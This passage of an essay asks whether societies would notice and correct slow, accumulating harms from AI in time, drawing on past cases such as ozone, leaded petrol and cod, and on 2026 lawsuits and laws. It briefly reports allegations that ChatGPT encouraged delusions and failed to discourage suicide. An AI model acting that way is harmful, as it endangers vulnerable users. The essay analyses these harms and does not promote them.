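| Antibiotic resistance | Often, even when use falls | Yes | 1940s | Only for some drugs and places |

Nearly every condition favored protecting the ozone layer. Scientists could measure it directly, and one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Chemical firms could sell substitutes, and the layer could recover once chlorine levels fell.

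Measurement is necessary but not enough. Hospitals have measured antibiotic resistance for decades, yet it has kept spreading. A bad indicator can also be worse than none, as when the trawlers' steady catches reassured the people who set the fishing limits.

A ban is much easier to negotiate and enforce with a few producers than with millions of doctors, patients and farmers. But a small industry can also resist effectively. The lead additive eventually had only one major maker, Innospec, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials to keep buying it. Leaded petrol also had substitutes from the start, since engineers in the 1920s knew that alcohol could do the same job. Having few producers and available substitutes makes reversal possible, though it can still be slow.

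People who made their living from cod had no good substitute for it, which helps explain why the government delayed. The neighbouring stocks also show that stopping the cause may not be enough if the system has already changed. Four well-known cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since the ozone case met all the conditions.

By these tests, AI harms fall somewhere between ozone and antibiotics. Nobody regularly measures trust in recordings or the quality of human oversight, though some hospitals have good records of doctors' skills. A few companies make the most capable systems, which should help regulators, but millions of organisations decide how to use them, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Courts can use witnesses and chains of custody instead of relying on unsupported video, but an office that replaces AI with trained staff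 must pay more. Lost skills seem recoverable as long as someone can still teach them. AI most resembles antibiotics in that much of the harm comes from the same use as the benefit. An official who leaves every claim to AI gets out of practice at deciding claims, whereas a spray can works just as well without CFCs.

### What is missing from the record?

None of these harms ended civilisation or came close. This supports sceptics of the accumulative hypothesis, because even in the worst cases people eventually noticed and most of society carried on. But many small harms have added up to permanent losses, such as the extinction of the passenger pigeon. It was once probably the most numerous bird in North America, until people shot and trapped it in enormous numbers and cleared the forests where it nested. The last one died in a zoo in 1914. Only one species was lost, though, and the society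 that caused the extinction survived.

The sceptic's evidence has a gap, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Suppose such a catastrophe had a 1% chance each century in one world and a 50% chance in another. Historians in either world would find no past case. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some reply that our survival is evidence that we live in the safer world, since the dangerous one would be much less likely to still have historians.

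The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, for two reasons. First, societies have been closely connected worldwide for only a century or two, so they would most likely have survived so far even with a 10% risk per century. Second, many of the outcomes people fear from AI would leave witnesses. People who had permanently lost control of their institutions could still write about it, so the absence of a past global case is real evidence about that kind of loss, though it covers only a short period.

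The historical record also has less dramatic gaps. Harms that people fixed early rarely become famous, which makes accumulation look more dangerous than it is. This is offset to some unknown degree by harms that are missing because nobody has measured them.

The past cases also differ from AI in that none of them did much damage to people's ability to notice harm, which should worry the sceptic more. Thinner ozone did not make the instruments that measure it less accurate, and fishermen could still see that their nets were empty. Lead comes closest, because it impaired learning, but scientists could still measure it in blood. Companies with something to lose delayed the response, as the Post Office did over Horizon, but outsiders could collect their own evidence. The forged recordings, lost skills and careless oversight that AI can bring would make that harder. A journalist investigating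 a benefits office in 2040 might have leaked recordings that nobody trusts and no experienced official to explain what the files should have said.

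## Would societies notice and correct course in time?

In most of the past cases people noticed the damage, but often decades after it began. Whether a similar delay would be too long with AI depends partly on how fast AI spreads, and the best-known argument for optimism starts with that speed.

### Is there time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory builds it, and that organisations change slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI takes decades to change courts and hospitals, people will have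 that long to see what is going wrong. Societies have also corrected automated systems quickly when they had to. Automated trading probably contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market, and new curbs on trading followed.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict and prevent each harm. They recommend resilience instead, the capacity to deal with harm and keep working. Their proposals include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. Most of these measures would add to a society's capacity for repair.

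"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the loss of social trust, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover. The paper compares this view to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but her account relies heavily on attackers such as hackers, while the paper is concerned with companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. It also differs in holding that such risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". A follow-up in the newsletter of the same name concedes that the paper should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as sudden catastrophes.

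Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption is getting old. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly reply that the number of users is weak evidence of how much work they hand over to AI, but programmers have handed over a great deal in under two years.

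In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. The same is true of someone who forges a clip for a custody hearing, or an official who quietly pastes claims into a chatbot. Another critic objects in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan also limits his own claim in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves.

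Extra time also helps only if people use it. Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading optimists, think societies could correct course, but not that societies are already doing so. In their view, resilience requires ordinary policymaking by many agencies working together, which the US government does badly, and they call its record on resilience so far "underwhelming". In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and called for serious institutional reform.

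### Would people fight back?

Jedlička has a different reason to doubt a slow slide into catastrophe: people would resist it. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, society declines without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that new technology has repeatedly provoked organised revolt, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

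People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could instead provoke strikes, laws or boycotts that prevent the outcome people feared. Jedlička calls a sudden change of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks it could happen before AI reaches any technical threshold.

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, one of Jedlička's examples, shows that people can act early. After almost five months, the writers won a contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. Most of the loss they feared had not yet happened. But they had a strong union, a small group of employers to bargain with and an obvious stake in the result. The Luddites are a less encouraging example. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry went on mechanising.

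Opposition doesn't always reduce the damage, either. Jedlička accepts that a government may become more secure after suppressing a revolt, which could delay change for decades. People whose jobs depend on AI might also form a powerful bloc to defend it. People mostly resist losses they can feel, and in Anthropic's study, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgment, so they had little reason to resist.

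Jedlička is right that accounts that leave out opposition are incomplete. Opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but it would not necessarily win. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but that does not guarantee they will escape this one.

### How sensible choices can end badly

Economists and philosophers have studied how people can reach a result they would have rejected if asked. In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus whenever they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts how the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn used the case in 1966 to illustrate what he called the "tyranny of small decisions".

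If 10,000 people would each have paid $20 a year to have the train available on snowy days, that availability was worth $200,000 a year to them, and the line would have been worth keeping even if it lost $150,000 a year. But the railway sold only single-trip tickets, so nobody could pay to keep the train available. Travellers who drove on sunny days did nothing wrong, and the railway responded sensibly to its sales, so there was no obvious wrongdoer to stop.

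A benefits office could lose its experienced officials in the same way. If it kept a counter where they decided claims without AI, most families would still choose the AI system because it was faster. Managers would close the counter for lack of demand, and families would miss it when the AI failed. Many governments subsidise rural trains to prevent this kind of loss. Someone could likewise ask families whether to keep the counter, but they would first have to realise that the families' separate choices were deciding that question.

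The philosopher Derek Parfit considered harms that are too small for anyone to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a thousand torturers each turn a switch a thousand times on a single victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they take the victim from mild to severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

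Parfit argues that each of these "harmless torturers" acts just as wrongly as before. One explanation is that pain can worsen too slightly to notice, so each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people. Anyone who rejects this explanation can still say that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes severe pain. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such effects, but finds his main arguments "highly questionable".

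If Parfit's conclusion is right, a company can't excuse itself by saying that its tool made only 100 of the 5,000 forgeries that turned judges against video. But under his principle about groups, the people to blame are those who know what they are doing together, as the torturers do. A trainee who lets AI assess a claim may not know that thousands of others are doing the same, or that their profession is losing a skill as a result. Measuring and publishing the total harm would therefore inform regulators and also take away the contributors' best excuse, which is that they didn't know.

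Even a person who knows everything and acts alone can go wrong, as the philosopher Warren Quinn showed in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Quinn's case of a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, and he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he can move up one setting and be paid $10,000, but he can never go back down. Once a week he can also try all the settings before returning to his own, so he knows that the high ones are agony.

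In a thought experiment, a man is offered $10,000 each week to accept an increase in pain too small for him to notice. Each increase seems worth accepting. If he always accepts, then after about 19 years he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, which he would never have accepted for any amount of money. Nobody deceived him, and he had nobody else to coordinate with, so better information and better cooperation may not be enough to stop a society from going too far.

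The managers who cut reviews from thirty minutes to three and then approved claims automatically took steps of this kind. Unlike the man with the device, they could undo most of those steps. Quinn's puzzle fits best when a step is hard to reverse, for example when the last official who could train others retires.

### Could a society choose a stopping point in advance?

The usual answer to Quinn's puzzle is that the man should choose a setting in advance, such as 200, and stop there with $2 million. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman think it can be rational to stick to a good plan even when one more step looks better at the time. Quinn's own answer was similar. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he held that a person is still bound by a reasonable strategy if they correctly anticipated all the later facts when they chose it.

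Tenenbaum and Raffman think a person can stop in time without a plan. Someone browsing the web instead of writing a memo can always browse for one more second and still finish. To get the memo done, they only have to stop early enough, and the exact moment doesn't matter. This is good news for AI, because nobody knows where the thresholds are, and a society could stop well short of them without locating them. But it would have to give up a real benefit at a moment when taking it would do no visible harm.

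A person who doubts their willpower can make a plan harder to break, for example by putting savings into a pension with a penalty for early withdrawal. Governments find it harder to commit to a plan in this way, because each one can usually repeal what the last one did, as happened with the American rules on cumulative effects. A treaty or constitutional rule would be harder to undo.

It is also hard to know what to limit. Quinn's principle covers strategies that anticipated the later facts, and people have been bad at anticipating AI's social effects. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the harm chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. A limit on one predicted harm might therefore guard against the wrong thing.

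A limit based on the capacity for repair would require less foresight. A benefits office could commit to giving AI no new tasks whenever recruits' accuracy when working without AI fell below 70%. Managers wouldn't have to predict what might cause the fall, because the rule would apply whatever the cause.

### Would people remember what they had lost?

People can let even a good limit weaken if they forget what it was meant to protect. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. He called this *shifting baselines*. If officials' accuracy without AI fell by one percentage point a year, it would go from 90% to 60% in thirty years. But an official who worked for only ten of those years would see a fall of ten points, and might attribute it to harder cases.

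Environmental assessors have a similar problem when a developer asks to change a project they have already approved. *When projects change after assessment* calls this a "creeping baseline" because the assessors' frame of reference shifts and narrows. An office that upgrades its AI system will probably do the same, comparing the new version with the old one rather than with what its staff could do before they had either.

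Memory can fade quickly in an office with high turnover. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, fewer than a quarter of the original staff will remain after five. A sudden loss therefore leaves less time to respond than a gradual one, but more people remember what things were like before. An office can protect itself cheaply by testing its staff before it brings in AI and keeping the dated results.

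### What did people correct in 2026?

Public and legal reactions to AI grew much stronger in 2026, as Jedlička would expect. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued it in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The allegations are still unproven, but the suits show that officials are willing to challenge one of the largest AI companies.

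In the European Union, a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, began to apply on 2 December. The amendment that added the ban to the AI Act came into force in July, and it also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in benefits offices. The EU had practical reasons for the delay, but the difference in timing suggests that legislators act sooner on harms that victims can already show them. A woman whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her can show a legislator what happened, but a family that will lose a benefit in 2035 has no evidence yet, because the harm will come only once officials can no longer spot the AI's mistakes.

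AI was also a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The news outlet Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

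Electricity bills are an exception to the pattern of dramatic harms with obvious victims. A slightly higher bill is a small harm, spread over millions of households, with no single event behind it. Voters noticed it anyway, because every household gets a regular statement of the cost. People may therefore be able to correct slow losses that somebody measures and reports to them, but they get no regular report of how many AI mistakes their officials miss.

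Attention to AI safety seems to follow events. Amber Sinha of Tech Policy Press writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that safety concerns have taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023. In September 2026 the triggers were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alarm over such events may lead to useful laws, but a slow loss of skill will not cause that kind of alarm.

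The corrections of 2026 mostly concerned harms that people could see or feel, so they don't prove that societies will also catch the slow ones. Two responses are more encouraging. The Fields medallists complained about a loss of understanding that has no particular victim, and programmers resumed reviewing AI-written code without waiting for a disaster. In both cases, though, the people who noticed were experts who still had the relevant skill.

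Lawsuits over visible harms could also expose slow ones. The Horizon lawsuit uncovered company records, and the cases against OpenAI might uncover records that show how users' behaviour changes over months.

### Which comes first?

The disagreement is largely about whether AI will damage the means of correcting course before societies begin to use them. Narayanan, Kapoor and Jedlička expect people to respond while courts, elections and unions still work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can weaken the means people would use to respond, including voting and consumer choice.

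Whether a society can correct course in time depends partly on how fast the damage builds up. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Suppose a country took as long to start reversing some AI harm, and could do so only with at least 60% of its present capacity to investigate problems and enforce laws. If it lost two percentage points of that capacity a year, it would have 74% left when it was ready to act. If it lost four points a year, it would reach the 60% limit after ten years and have only 48% left after 13. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. The delay would probably also grow with the damage, because a country with weaker courts and newspapers takes longer to notice a problem.

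Countries can also help each other recover lost skills. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one of them kept more of its officials and doctors practising their skills, the others could see what they had lost and bring in people to teach those skills. This would fail only if every country lost the same skills at about the same time, which is more likely if competition pushes them all to adopt AI in the same way.

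The events of 2026 suggest that AI has not yet damaged the ability of the United States or Europe to correct course. Prosecutors sued, legislators banned a product and voters changed the Congress. Transformer reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while groups that favour AI safety did well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI money already controls politics. These events are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when AI may do more of the work that gives people their influence.

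Several things that people could observe over the next few years would help to settle the question:

| What to watch | Would suggest correction in time | Would suggest correction too late |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' skill without AI | It falls, and managers respond while experienced staff can still teach | It falls for years, and nobody tests it or acts on the results |
| Laws on slow losses | Legislators require tests of skill and oversight before any scandal | Legislators act only after deaths, or cut the measurements |
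| Genuine recordings of wrongdoing | They still lead to inquiries and resignations | Officials regularly escape by calling them fake |
| Elections | Winners pass and enforce AI laws that large AI companies oppose | Winners promise such laws but can't pass or enforce them |
| Delay between warning and response | It gets shorter as people gain experience with AI | It gets longer, even for harms that researchers have measured well |

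The last row may be the most informative because it directly tests society's ability to correct course. Anyone could start now to record when researchers first documented each kind of AI harm and when a government, company or profession first responded effectively. A single long delay would prove little, since governments were slow long before AI. But if the delays kept growing for harms that were similarly hard to address, that would be a good reason to think this ability was declining.
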